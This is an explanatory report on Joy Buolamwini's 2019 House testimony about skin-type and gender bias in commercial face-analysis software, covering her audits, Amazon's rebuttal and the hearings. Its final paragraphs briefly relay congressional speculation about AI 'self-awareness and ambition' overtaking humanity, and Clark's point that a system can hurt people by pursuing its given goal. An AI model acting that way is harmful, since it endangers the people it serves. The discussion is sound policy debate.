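# Joy Buolamwini's 2019 House Science Committee testimony on bias in facial analysis

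## The audits of commercial face software before the hearing

Joy Buolamwini is a computer scientist and the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, an organisation that works against bias in software. On June 26, 2019, while a graduate researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), she testified to the House Committee on Science, Space and Technology at its hearing "Artificial Intelligence: Societal and Ethical Implications". On May 22, she had asked Congress, at a House Oversight Committee hearing, for a moratorium on police use of facial recognition until stated conditions were met. She did not ask for one in her June testimony. Much of her evidence at both hearings came from two audits of commercial face software, published in 2018 and 2019.

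The research grew out of a failed student project, a system that Buolamwini built in the 2015–16 school year on face-tracking code she had found online. It worked on her lighter-skinned colleagues. But it detected her own face consistently only when she put on a white mask, as she recounts in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), her submission to the Science Committee. When she then tried her photograph on commercial products, some found no face in it and others labelled her male, according to the MIT Media Lab's web page for the project, *Gender Shades*.

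Face software performs four tasks that are easy to confuse. Face detection finds a face in an image, which is the step that failed on Buolamwini. Classification attaches a label to a face, such as an age bracket or, in gender classification, "male" or "female". Verification compares a face with one claimed identity, as a phone does before it unlocks. Identification searches for a face among many known people, as police do with a picture of a suspect. Facial recognition covers verification and identification, while facial analysis covers all four tasks. Buolamwini (2019) made the same distinction in the *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, which she gave the Oversight Committee in May, and urged lawmakers not to regulate recognition alone. Her audits measured only gender classification.

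### Why nobody had noticed

Engineers usually judge face software on a benchmark, a fixed set of labelled photographs, and report the share it gets right. Buolamwini wanted to know why she kept hearing about breakthroughs in a technology that kept failing on her, and concluded that the benchmarks included few people who looked like her. In 2014 Facebook researchers reached 97.35% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of celebrity photographs that the field treated as its gold standard. Buolamwini told the Science Committee that the set was 77.5% male and 83.5% White. Software could do badly on darker-skinned women and still score very well because the test contained so few of them.

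Newer benchmarks had the same fault. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who was then at Microsoft Research, labelled the people in two of them by skin type. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, and darker-skinned women made up 4.4%. IJB-A was released by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests facial recognition software. In Adience, a set built for testing gender and age classification, 86.2% of the people were lighter-skinned.

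### The 2018 audit

Buolamwini and Gebru built their own benchmark, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They used politicians because they are public figures whose portraits governments post under permissive licences. They picked countries with many women in parliament, and chose three in Africa and three in northern Europe to get a range of skin types.

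Three annotators, including the authors, labelled each face, and a dermatologist assigned its final type on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point scale of skin types that doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Gender Shades grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. It used only two groups because anyone judging skin type from a photograph can easily be off by one step. Gender labels came from names, titles and appearance. Gender Shades avoided race as a category because skin varies widely among people of one race, and because racial categories differ between countries and change over time.

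In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through three commercial gender classifiers. Microsoft and IBM were large sellers. Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii, let them check whether a system built in Asia would show a different pattern, as earlier research on facial recognition had suggested. The results, as percentages of faces given the wrong gender, were these:

| Vendor | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
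|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

The Face++ results show why the authors insisted on an intersectional audit, which reports errors for combinations of skin type and gender. Face++ had a slightly lower error rate for darker-skinned men than for lighter-skinned men. Nearly all of its errors were on women, especially darker-skinned women. The error rates by skin type alone, 16.5% for darker faces and 4.7% for lighter ones, would wrongly suggest that it served darker-skinned men badly.

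Buolamwini and Gebru define their error rate as one minus the "positive predictive value", a term that normally refers to the share of a given label's predictions that are correct. But their figures appear to be simply the share of each group that the software got wrong. Averaging Microsoft's four subgroup rates, weighted by group size, gives 6.3%, its published overall rate. The same calculation also gives IBM's published overall rate.

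Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether image quality explained the errors, because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. They looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members' skin types varied most. Microsoft's software got 23.8% of darker-skinned women there wrong and made no mistakes on men or lighter-skinned women. IBM and Face++ also did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of 33.1% and 36.0%. These results are good evidence that image quality was not the whole explanation, but they do not prove that skin colour itself caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru noted that darker skin may go along with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the vendors' training data, which the researchers could not inspect.

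The June testimony cites an error rate "as high as 47%" for women with the darkest skin, a figure from a finer breakdown of the same audit. For women of type VI, two of the three systems had error rates of 46.5% and 46.8%, according to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*. Guessing at random between two labels would be wrong half the time, so the two systems did barely better than chance for these women. They were not choosing at random, though, since they often labelled these women as men but hardly ever labelled lighter-skinned men as women. The figure also rests on a smaller sample than the headline rates, because type VI women were only some of the roughly 270 darker-skinned women in the benchmark.

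Buolamwini's written testimony says that error rates for men with "skin-types perceived as white" were no more than ".08%", but the maximum published in the paper is 0.8%. Elsewhere in the testimony she gives "no more than 1%". The .08% looks like a misplaced decimal point and hardly matters next to an error rate of 34.7%, but the paper's figure is the one to quote.

Buolamwini told Congress about "white men" and "women of color", but the audits grouped people by skin tone and measured neither group. A light-skinned Latina is a woman of color in ordinary American usage, yet the audits would have classed her as lighter-skinned. Their finding concerns darker-skinned women, most of them African. About 570 of the 589 darker-skinned people in the benchmark sat in its three African parliaments, and the benchmark included no parliament from Asia or Latin America.

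### The 2019 retest

Buolamwini then worked on a follow-up study with Inioluwa Deborah Raji, an undergraduate researcher at the time. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) examined what companies did after an audit had publicly named them. On August 21, 2018, they ran the same benchmark through new versions of the three original products. They also added two companies: Kairos, a small firm whose founder had responded publicly to *Gender Shades*, and Amazon, which had sold its Rekognition software to police.

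All three of the original vendors had improved, most of all on darker-skinned women, the group for which their error rates had been highest. Microsoft's error rate for that group fell from 20.8% to 1.5%, Face++'s from 34.5% to 4.1% and IBM's from 34.7% to 17.0%. Amazon's was 31.4% and Kairos's was 22.5%, though neither company's software made any errors on lighter-skinned men.

Raji and Buolamwini read this as a sign that public naming works. The timing fits, since all three named companies released new versions within about six months of publication. But there is no earlier measurement for Amazon or Kairos, so nobody can tell whether they were improving more slowly or had started from a worse position. Ruchir Puri, IBM's chief architect for Watson, also told MIT News that the company had been working on its new model for eight or nine months and that it "isn't specifically a response to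 her paper", although IBM had taken up Buolamwini's questions directly. Puri credited both a more balanced set of half a million images and a different neural network, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from better data.

The follow-up also excluded faces the software failed to detect. That is reasonable for measuring gender classification, but the software's failure to detect Buolamwini's face until she wore a white mask would not have counted as an error.

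Amazon's result shows how an average can bury a failure of this size. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the 1,270 faces, or about 271 people. An error rate of 31.37% means that Rekognition labelled 85 of them as men. Its overall error rate was 8.66%, which is 110 mistakes in all (assuming that it processed every face). Darker-skinned women were therefore about a fifth of the people and more than three quarters of the mistakes. The remaining 999 people account for only 25 errors, a rate of 2.5%. As a weighted average:

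0.213 × 31.37% ≈ 6.7 percentage points, out of a total of 8.66.

Darker-skinned women are 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, so on a benchmark with the same make-up, the same failure would add only 1.4 points to the overall error rate. A buyer who saw only the overall accuracy would have no reason to suspect the failure.

### Amazon's objections

The study came out in late January 2019, and Amazon responded at once. Matt Wood, general manager of artificial intelligence at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, called it "misleading" in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He objected mainly that Raji and Buolamwini had tested the wrong feature. Rekognition has one feature that describes a face (smile, glasses, gender) and another that matches faces to identities. Wood, who reserves the term "facial analysis" for the first, wrote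 that the two use completely different technology and training data. In his account, people use the descriptive labels mostly to search photo collections, and the labels contain nothing that could identify a person. Police use the matching feature, so by his reasoning a test of gender labels could not show how often Rekognition would point police to the wrong suspect.

Wood next objected that the researchers had not stated what confidence threshold they used. Rekognition attaches a confidence score to each result, and the user decides how high that score must be before acting on it. Amazon advised police to accept only matches scored at 99% or more, and to treat even those as one piece of evidence among others. Wood wrote that results changed greatly at the recommended level. The researchers had also tested a version that predated significant improvements Amazon made in November 2018.

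Wood cited AWS's own tests. The company had run the newer version's gender classifier on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. It had also searched for parliamentary portraits among a million other faces and got no false matches at the 99% threshold. He added that AWS could not reproduce the study and that the researchers had not accepted its offers to collaborate.

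Michael Punke, Amazon's vice president for global public policy, broadened the criticism in AWS's *Some Thoughts on Facial Recognition Legislation*. He wrote that outside groups testing Rekognition had in each case not used it "properly" and had refused to publish their training data and testing parameters. He also called for national legislation, human review of police matches and independent testing standards, and reported that Amazon had received no complaint of police misuse in more than two years.

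The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, shared Amazon's objection about tasks. Its *Note to Press* (2019) criticised newspapers on the same ground. The New York Times had moved in a few sentences from Amazon's sales to police to Rekognition's errors in guessing gender, as though those errors showed how well the software worked for police.

### The reply, and which objections hold

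Buolamwini answered Wood in a long post. She argued that any system that analyses faces needs testing for harmful bias, whatever its task, and that even accurate facial recognition can be abused, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. In late March, a group of AI researchers published an open letter that defended the study and called on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to law enforcement. Around 45 people signed at first, according to Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon's Rekognition*. By the June hearing, more than 70 had signed, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. At the hearing, Buolamwini used the dispute to argue for research funding independent of companies.

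Wood was right that gender classification is not identification. A 31% error rate on one does not establish the error rate on the other, and Buolamwini and Gebru had left detection, verification and identification to future work. Buolamwini argued that similar methods are likely to carry similar biases. Her audits could not establish this, but it was a sensible reason to test recognition directly, as NIST later did. Wood's objection does not affect the finding that the gender classification feature Amazon was selling in August 2018 mislabelled nearly a third of darker-skinned women.

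The point about thresholds is partly right, because the choice of threshold can change an audit's result a great deal. IBM repeated the first audit on comparable images and reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women, where Raji and Buolamwini had measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the results that its software scored above 99%, while the auditors took whichever label scored higher. An audit should therefore state its threshold. But a high threshold lowers the error rate partly by discarding difficult faces, which are not a random selection. In the 2018 audit, IBM's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people and ranged down to about 0.75 for darker-skinned women. A 99% cut-off would leave more of those women with no answer, which is also a failure. The 99% figure in Wood's post was advice to police about matching faces, not about labelling gender. Biometric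 Update reported that the sheriff's office in Washington County had told Gizmodo that it neither set nor used a confidence threshold, despite Amazon's advice.

Amazon had released a newer version by the time the study appeared, and it may well have been better. Wood's post is weak evidence of that because it gives no error rates and sorts people by ethnicity instead of skin type. His search of parliamentary portraits is even weaker evidence, because a strict threshold makes false matches rare and he did not report how many true matches the search missed.

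The charge of secrecy against the auditors is mostly wrong. They had no training data to withhold because they had not trained any models. Buolamwini's method had been public since her 2017 master's thesis, and the test images were available for non-commercial use. Buolamwini acknowledged in June that a company might be unable to accept those terms, but researchers at IBM and Microsoft had instead assembled comparable images by following the instructions in the 2018 paper.

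## What Buolamwini asked of Congress in May and June 2019

On May 22, 2019, Buolamwini told the House Oversight Committee that "at a minimum" Congress should pass a moratorium on police use of facial recognition. She said the technology was open to abuse, lacked oversight and was still immature (House Committee on Oversight and Reform, *Facial Recognition Technology*, hearing transcript, 2019). On June 26 she gave the Science Committee a longer list of requests, which were mostly about AI in general and did not include a moratorium.

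### The moratorium request

The moratorium would have applied only to law enforcement agencies. Landlords, employers and shops could have kept using facial analysis software, though Buolamwini wanted other rules for them, such as requiring people's explicit consent before using it in consumer products.

Her wording varied on what police would have to stop doing. In her spoken statement she asked for a halt to facial recognition, but her written recommendation also covered "other facial analysis technologies", which would include software that sorts people by skin tone or predicts their gender. She wrote in some places of halting "adoption", which would stop new purchases, and in others of prohibiting "use", which would also shut down the systems police already had. She probably meant "use", since she chose that word in her formal recommendation.

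The moratorium would last until the government, in partnership with communities, adopted regulations to make police use "responsible, accountable, and transparent". She set no accuracy target, so a vendor could not have ended the moratorium by improving its software. She also set no date and did not say exactly what the regulations had to contain, which would have left Congress to decide when they were good enough.

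The reason Buolamwini explained most fully was the lack of oversight. Police departments in the United States did not report how well their systems worked in practice, and no law set a minimum accuracy. In Britain, South Wales Police had reported that 91% of its system's matches were false positives. Buolamwini had also lost faith in self-regulation. In 2018 her organisation and a Georgetown University law centre had launched the Safe Face Pledge, a set of public commitments for companies that sell facial analysis. Very few signed, and many of the best-known vendors refused when asked directly.

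On civil liberties, she argued that people's faces are always visible and that they can't change them after a leak. She pointed to China's use of the technology to track Uighur Muslims. She also cited a report in The Intercept that IBM had used secret New York police footage to develop a tool for searching video by skin tone, hair colour and facial hair. In Brooklyn, she noted, 134 tenants were fighting their landlord's plan for a facial recognition entry system, and she warned that the government could end up with the face data it gathered.

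Her last reason was that facial recognition makes more errors on some groups than on others. Her own audits had measured gender classification, so she needed other people's research to support this claim. The most relevant was a government-backed study, published in February 2019, which found that 11 commercial facial recognition systems were less accurate on people with darker skin and took longer to process their faces. Buolamwini also said that in April 2019, facial recognition had misidentified Amara Majeed, a Brown University student, as a suspect in the Easter bombings in Sri Lanka. The police there corrected the mistake, but Majeed still received death threats. This case shows how much harm one error can do, but not how often American police make such errors, which nobody could tell without published results from police departments.

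### Error inequity and exclusion overhead

The Science Committee held its June hearing to discuss AI as a whole, and much of what Buolamwini submitted was not about faces. She described an Amazon hiring tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's", and a skin cancer detector that had matched dermatologists' accuracy, but in a test on overwhelmingly lighter-skinned people. She used two terms of her own to explain how such failures affect people.

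"Error (in)equity" is her term for failures that fall more heavily on some groups than on others, especially groups that are already vulnerable. Her main example was pedestrian detection, the software that finds people in images from a self-driving car's cameras. An Oxford University researcher had just presented a study of 24 leading detection methods at a workshop. The methods missed children more often than adults, by a statistically significant margin. Researchers at Georgia Tech had also found detectors less accurate on people with darker skin, and blamed training data that contained too few of them.

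Supporters of self-driving cars argue that they will reduce road deaths, which then stood at more than 35,000 a year in the United States. Buolamwini responded by asking whose lives the cars would save. A car could lower the total and still leave children at greater risk than adults. The Oxford study is only indirect evidence of such a gap, because it tested software on images rather than cars on roads. Many self-driving cars also carry radar or laser sensors, and they record the same pedestrian in many consecutive frames. Buolamwini gave no figure for the gap and told the committee only that it "motivates concerns".

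Exclusion overhead is the extra time and effort people must spend when a system was not designed for them. Her example was Uber's identity check, in which drivers must occasionally photograph themselves and facial recognition software compares the photograph with their profile picture. One transgender driver reported more than 100 of these checks in 18 months. The driver had to pull over for each one, losing working time, and Uber eventually suspended the account because the photographs did not match.

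An ordinary accuracy figure would miss most of this burden. If the driver passed 99 checks and failed the last, the software would score 99%, even though the driver had to stop 100 times. But Buolamwini did not say how often Uber checked other drivers, so her example cannot show how much of the burden was extra. She also cited a lawsuit that another driver, William Fambrough, had filed against Uber on May 20. He said that the app did not recognise his dark skin and that he had no way to contest the loss of his account. According to the transcript, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Buolamwini told the committee that he had tried lightening his photographs so that the software would recognise his face.

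### Five causes of harm

Buolamwini traced these harms to five causes. One, which she called "privileged ignorance", was that the people who make decisions about AI seldom suffer when it fails. After her first audit, a company's head of quality assurance told her it was regrettable that the company had never tested its product on darker-skinned faces. It had not bothered because it could sell the product without such tests. She thought more diverse hiring would help but would not be enough. Some companies with executives of colour knew about the problem and still sold biased products, partly because the models and data available to them were biased.

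Misleading evaluations were another cause. Her audits had shown how a benchmark with few darker-skinned people can hide a failure, and in June she added IBM researchers' figures on seven prominent face datasets. Lighter-skinned people made up between 64% and 95% of each.

Collecting more faces can correct a skewed dataset, but it can also worsen another of her five problems, because companies and researchers often gather photographs from the internet without asking the people in them. Ever, a photo storage app, had used its customers' private pictures to train facial recognition. Buolamwini therefore wanted both more balanced datasets and stronger consent requirements for data, but she did not explain how researchers should pursue both when people decline to take part.

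Buolamwini also blamed the habit of testing one trait at a time, such as race or gender alone. Her criticism drew on the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who showed in 1989 that American courts were rejecting discrimination claims by Black women. The women had to show that an employer discriminated against all women or against all Black people, so an employer that treated White women and Black men fairly could escape liability for how it treated Black women. Buolamwini applied the same reasoning to software in her intersectional audits.

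Her final concern was corporate influence on research. Amazon was helping to pay for a National Science Foundation (NSF) programme on fairness in AI, only months after its executives had attacked her work on the subject. The NSF was to choose the projects without Amazon's input, but Buolamwini wrote that she was still less inclined to apply for NSF money in that field. Amazon's sponsorship could harm research even if the company never tried to steer a grant, because researchers who expect a sponsor to be hostile may not apply.

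### The remedies

Many of her remedies relied on the government's power as a buyer of software and a funder of research:

- **Audits:** NIST would have to run intersectional audits when it tests algorithms, by itself or with universities or certified independent bodies. Companies that sell AI to public agencies would have to undergo them regularly. In May she had already asked NIST to report results for combined groups in its facial recognition tests.
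- **Documentation:** Government-funded researchers working on AI that deals with people would have to record which demographic groups their data included and which it left out. She told the committee that this was the very least it should require.
- **Community review boards:** Vendors to public agencies would have to submit to boards that included members of the communities most affected by their products.
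- **Legal protection for auditors:** Congress would change the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, so that it no longer threatened researchers who test commercial systems in the public interest.
- **Independent funding:** Research on the ethics and fairness of AI would get money from a source free of conflicts of interest.

In May, Buolamwini wrote that some audit methods "arguably" fall under the hacking law, but in June she said that it "criminalizes" certain research on bias. The May wording is safer, because the law punishes access to a computer without authorisation, and it was still disputed whether that covered a researcher who only broke a website's terms of use. Either way, the threat of prosecution could deter auditors, particularly if a vendor disliked their findings.

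These measures would have had less effect on purely private uses of AI. For example, a company that sold hiring software only to private employers and took no federal research money could have avoided most of them. Buolamwini called for outside testing and regulatory oversight of AI in employment, but gave far less detail about how either would work.

### The AI accountability tax

To pay for independent research, she proposed an "AI accountability tax" on companies that use AI on a large part of the American population. The money would also support people harmed by AI. She calculated that a levy of 0.5% on the annual revenue of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Apple would raise $4.4 billion. That implies a combined revenue of:

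$4.4 billion ÷ 0.005 = $880 billion

The companies' annual reports for 2018 bear her out:

| Company | 2018 revenue ($ billion) | Tax at 0.5% ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 265.6 | 1.33 |
| Amazon | 232.9 | 1.16 |
| Alphabet | 136.8 | 0.68 |
| Microsoft | 110.4 | 0.55 |
| IBM | 79.6 | 0.40 |
| Facebook | 55.8 | 0.28 |
| Total | 881.1 | 4.41 |

These are worldwide revenues for each company's financial year, which ended in June for Microsoft and in September for Apple. A tax on American sales alone would have raised much less.

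Buolamwini chose revenue partly because Amazon had found ways to avoid corporate tax, which governments charge on profits. But a tax on revenue takes a larger share of profit from companies with thin margins. The levy would have taken nearly 12% of Amazon's 2018 profit of about $10.1 billion. Apple would have owed slightly more in dollars, but only about 2% of its $59.5 billion profit. The tax would also have applied to all of a company's sales, including those unrelated to AI.

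She never explained why the rate should be 0.5%, even when Representative Jerry McNerney asked how she had arrived at it. She suggested adding the tax to the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill then before Congress. As she described it to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, the bill applied to companies with more than $50 million in revenue that also reached more than a million consumers or held data on more than a million devices. The tax would then have covered many more companies than her six and raised more money. She did not say how the fund should divide the money between researchers and people harmed by AI, or how those people would prove their claims.

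### What she said about a pause in June

Buolamwini came closest to discussing a moratorium near the end of her spoken statement in June, when she said that public opposition to harmful uses of AI was growing. She cited San Francisco's recent ban on facial recognition and a proposed statewide moratorium in Massachusetts, but did not ask Congress to take similar action.

Later, in reply to Representative Paul Tonko, she said some "categorical uses" of AI should be off the table. Her example was a vision system that detects people, which could help a car avoid a pedestrian or help an armed drone find a target. A categorical limit goes further than a moratorium in that it has no end date. But she did not list the uses she would rule out, and her example did not involve police use of facial recognition.

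Self-driving cars are the only technology that her written testimony for June recommends holding back. She wrote that "keeping unproven technologies parked will preserve lives" until there were rigorous tests of who bears the harm. She also wrote that AI systems in policing, housing and employment needed outside evaluation "should there be legislative approval for deployment". With that wording, she left room for lawmakers to refuse approval but did not ask for a halt.

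The difference between her requests at the two hearings may simply reflect the committees' roles. The Science Committee oversees research agencies such as NIST and the NSF, which could carry out many of her June requests. She still supported a moratorium. In *Buolamwini Testimony in Support of S.1385 and H. 1538*, dated October 18, Buolamwini (2019) urged Massachusetts to halt government use of face surveillance until it had suitable regulations. This was broader than her May request to Congress, which covered only the police.

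### Would accurate software remove the objection?

If the problem with facial recognition is that it makes mistakes, and more of them on some groups, then better software would fix it, and a moratorium should end once the software passes a fair test. Much of Buolamwini's evidence in May fits this reading, since Majeed's case and the failures Buolamwini found in her audits were all mistakes.

But Buolamwini also wrote that, "regardless of accuracy", authoritarian governments, advertisers or personal enemies can abuse face-based tools. Two of the three reasons in her spoken request, the capacity for abuse and the lack of oversight, would apply equally to software that made no mistakes. Some of the uses she feared would become more dangerous as the software improved. For example, a tool that searches video by skin tone is more useful for racial profiling if it judges skin tone correctly. She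 told the Oversight Committee that, given mass surveillance, software's failure to detect her face "could be seen as a benefit".

Other witnesses made this argument more directly. At the June hearing, Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University, said that using "100 percent accurate AI" to monitor and control vulnerable people would still threaten basic freedoms. In May, Neema Singh Guliani of the American Civil Liberties Union had told the House Committee on Oversight and Reform that even perfect software would be used by police who stop and arrest people in poor and minority communities more often. Accurate software would still identify more people from those communities because police would search for them more. Clare Garvie of Georgetown Law added that a better algorithm cannot make up for a bad search. For example, New York police had once searched for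 a beer thief by submitting a photograph of the actor Woody Harrelson.

The case for a pause therefore did not depend on inaccuracy alone, although most of Buolamwini's figures measured it. The two arguments can conflict, because her audits pressed companies to make their products work better on darker-skinned people, and in recognition software the same improvement would make those people easier to track. Buolamwini tied the end of a moratorium to legal limits rather than an error rate, and this conflict is a good reason to do so.

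Her condition left open which uses the law should allow. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who also testified in May, was more specific. He proposed banning police from scanning faces indiscriminately, without suspicion of a crime. To search for a particular suspect, police would have to show probable cause, the standard for a search warrant, provide a sworn statement, and take steps to avoid collecting other people's faces.

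## How Congress responded

Members of both parties attacked unregulated facial recognition at the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's hearing on May 22, 2019. Elijah Cummings, the Democratic chairman, represented Baltimore, where police had used the technology to find and arrest people protesting over the death of Freddie Gray in 2015. Cummings had walked the streets during those protests and thought software had probably scanned him too. Jim Jordan of Ohio, the senior Republican, asked who had let the FBI search the driver's licence photographs of at least 18 states. Neema Singh Guliani of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told him that no state legislature had voted for it and that most drivers did not know. Jordan called for a "time out", according to the committee's transcript.

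Jordan mentioned the technology's errors on Black Americans, but he and other Republicans worried more about how a government could use it. Glenn Grothman imagined officials identifying everyone at a gun show. Justin Amash asked about worshippers and gun owners, and Thomas Massie said he also feared software that worked 100% of the time. Three Democrats on the committee, William Lacy Clay, Jimmy Gomez and Mark DeSaulnier, had been misidentified in an ACLU test of Amazon's Rekognition. The test, which cost about $12, compared photographs of members of Congress with 25,000 mug shots and produced 28 false matches. Gomez said his office had since held nine meetings with Amazon and that his concerns had only grown.

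Mark Meadows, a conservative Republican, told Cummings that he had "hit the sweet spot that brings progressives and conservatives together". Cummings said he expected to get legislation out, but he had not decided whether it should include "an all-out moratorium". Eleanor Holmes Norton warned that any new rules would now apply to things police were already doing. VentureBeat reported that a bipartisan group planned to draft a bill. It also misreported Buolamwini's criticism of NIST's datasets, writing that she said they included too many people of colour when she had said they included too few.

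Cummings asked Buolamwini what would end the moratorium she proposed. She said it should last until there was enough scientific evidence that the technology was mature, and that researchers did not yet know what thresholds it should meet. Her written recommendation had instead called for it to last until the technology was regulated. When Harley Rouda raised the question later, she cited both the immature technology and the lack of rules. She probably wanted both conditions met, but a bill based only on her answer to Cummings could have let vendors end the moratorium by passing a technical test, without limiting how police used the software afterwards.

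Cedric Alexander, a former president of the National Organization of Black Law Enforcement Executives, was the only witness to oppose a moratorium. He blamed police misuse on software companies that sold their products without proper training, and on departments that had no policies for using them. Cummings replied that a product was defective if it misidentified people. By the end, Alexander was willing to consider a pause if the problems were as serious as the others said, but he wanted to hear about the technology's benefits first.

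### The case for and against a moratorium

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the think tank that had shared Amazon's main objection to the audits, wrote to the committee the day before the hearing. ITIF (2019) called bans and moratoriums "misguided" because police would lose a useful tool. Without facial recognition, officers have to look through mug shots by hand or ask the public for help, which is slow and often inaccurate. Police in Fort Worth, Texas, were using the software to search online for missing children who might be victims of sex trafficking.

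ITIF also argued that critics had exaggerated the evidence of bias. In NIST's latest test of one-to-one matching, the best program made fewer errors on Black women than on White men. The ACLU had set Rekognition's confidence threshold at 80%, and Amazon said its recommended threshold of 99% would have cut the error rate on members of Congress from 5% to zero. ITIF added that people are often worse than computers at recognising faces of other races.

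The NIST result shows that a large gap is not inevitable, but it is little guide to the software a given police department had bought. It also came from verification, whereas police searching for a suspect need identification. ITIF's evidence on public opinion is weaker. In a poll by its own Center for Data Innovation, 26% of Americans wanted the government to strictly limit facial recognition, but only 18% did if limits came "at the expense of public safety". The second question was worded as if limits would make people less safe, which was part of what Congress had to decide.

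ITIF wanted more oversight. It asked Congress to have NIST test cloud-based products such as Amazon's and build more diverse sets of test images, which was close to what Buolamwini wanted. It also proposed national accuracy standards, including error rates by race and gender, and wanted any system bought with federal grants to meet those standards. Unlike Buolamwini, ITIF would have let police keep using the technology while agencies wrote the standards.

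On June 3, a coalition that included the ACLU, Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League and the conservative group FreedomWorks asked the Oversight Committee for a moratorium on federal use of facial recognition for policing and immigration. The moratorium would last until Congress had debated which uses, if any, to allow. *LGBT Tech Signs ACLU Coalition Letter Calling for Federal Moratorium* (Gutierrez, 2019) reproduces the letter. The signers noted that the FBI could search more than 400 million photographs and had no public policy requiring a warrant. No legislature had passed a law that explicitly authorised police use and set clear safeguards.

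Unlike Buolamwini's, their moratorium would not have directly stopped local police from using the technology. But it would have cut off federal grants for it, and Clare Garvie of Georgetown Law had told the House Committee on Oversight and Reform that those grants paid for most state and local systems. Cummings entered a coalition letter calling for a federal moratorium into the record of the committee's next hearing, on June 4.

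The letter also contained the mistake that ITIF had complained about. The signers claimed that leading "face recognition algorithms" were 30% inaccurate on women of color, a figure that appears to come from Buolamwini's audits of gender classification. Their argument did not depend on this figure, since most of it concerned secrecy and missing legal safeguards. Like Guliani in May, they objected to accurate software too.

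### The Science Committee's questions

Five weeks after Buolamwini's first appearance, the Science Committee held a broader hearing. She testified with Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, OpenAI policy director Jack Clark, and Georgia Tourassi, who ran a health data institute at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Eddie Bernice Johnson, the committee's Democratic chairwoman, said she wanted to learn how the United States could lead in developing AI ethically. She criticised the Trump administration's AI plans for treating ethics as an "add-on". Jim Baird, who gave the Republican opening statement, said the committee would spend the next few months on bipartisan legislation for a national AI strategy.

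Suzanne Bonamici, a Democrat from Oregon, asked how Congress could make more people aware of bias in AI. Buolamwini suggested a public education campaign called "Game of Tones". It would test everyday products, such as voice recognition, to show people how these products fail and what can be done about it.

Jerry McNerney of California asked Buolamwini how she had arrived at a 5% AI accountability tax. She corrected the rate to 0.5%, and McNerney moved on to diversity in the technology industry. Don Beyer of Virginia, the only other member to mention the tax, joked that his friends on Ways and Means, the House's tax-writing committee, would love it.

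Kendra Horn of Oklahoma asked how to identify bias and remedy it for the people it harms. Buolamwini replied that people turned down for a job may never learn that software played a part. Her organisation had heard from someone who interviewed at a large technology company and learned only afterwards that AI had been involved. She had asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, where people in that position should go. She also proposed university clinics, modelled on public interest law clinics, that would connect computing students with communities harmed by AI.

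Haley Stevens of Michigan cited a line from Buolamwini's written testimony, which said that society had entered the age of automation "overconfident and underprepared". Buolamwini credited the first half to the writer Cathy O'Neil and said she had added "underprepared" herself. She said part of the overconfidence was the belief that good intentions lead to good results. When people told her they wanted to use AI for good, she asked whether they had good AI to begin with or were "sending parachutes with holes".

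All of these members were Democrats. None of the five Republicans who asked questions addressed one to Buolamwini by name, though she answered two they put to the whole panel. Baird asked about research on veterans' health data, and Roger Marshall about the security of cancer records. Brian Babin asked where public agencies and companies could work together, and what would happen if another country dominated AI. Anthony Gonzalez asked about China setting technical standards and about deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings made with AI. Jenniffer González-Colón asked how to get carmakers to build self-driving cars that people with disabilities could use. This was close to Buolamwini's idea of exclusion overhead, but the question went to Tourassi.

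No member of either party asked about a pause, although it had dominated the May hearing and Buolamwini had briefly mentioned it in her opening statement.

### Conscious machines and "dumb AI"

Beyer counted 24 recommendations from the four witnesses and thanked them for being so concrete. He asked what he called "the Skynet question", after the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Clark recommended starting to measure today's systems, so that institutions able to assess more powerful ones would already exist. Beyer asked Buolamwini whether people should worry about consciousness emerging in AI. She said that people who worry about this sometimes miss the real problems of "dumb AI", and returned to the study in which pedestrian detectors missed children more often than adults. Beyer accepted the point but still wanted one more recommendation, on how to protect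 people if AI did become sentient.

Brad Sherman of California objected more strongly. He compared humanity to the Neanderthals, saying it was about to meet a more intelligent successor that it had built itself. He asked what share of AI research went into detecting and preventing "self-awareness and ambition", but nobody gave a figure. He said the danger should not be dismissed just because computers could not yet drive without hitting children.

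Buolamwini's example shows that poorly trained software can do harm now, but Sherman was right that it does not show that more capable systems will be safe. She also overstated her evidence when she said that badly trained systems were the ones "leading to the fatalities", because the study did not measure deaths. But Sherman's focus on self-awareness was too narrow, because a system does not need to be conscious to do serious damage. Clark had tried to tell him that a system can do such damage simply by pursuing the goal it was given in a way that hurts people.

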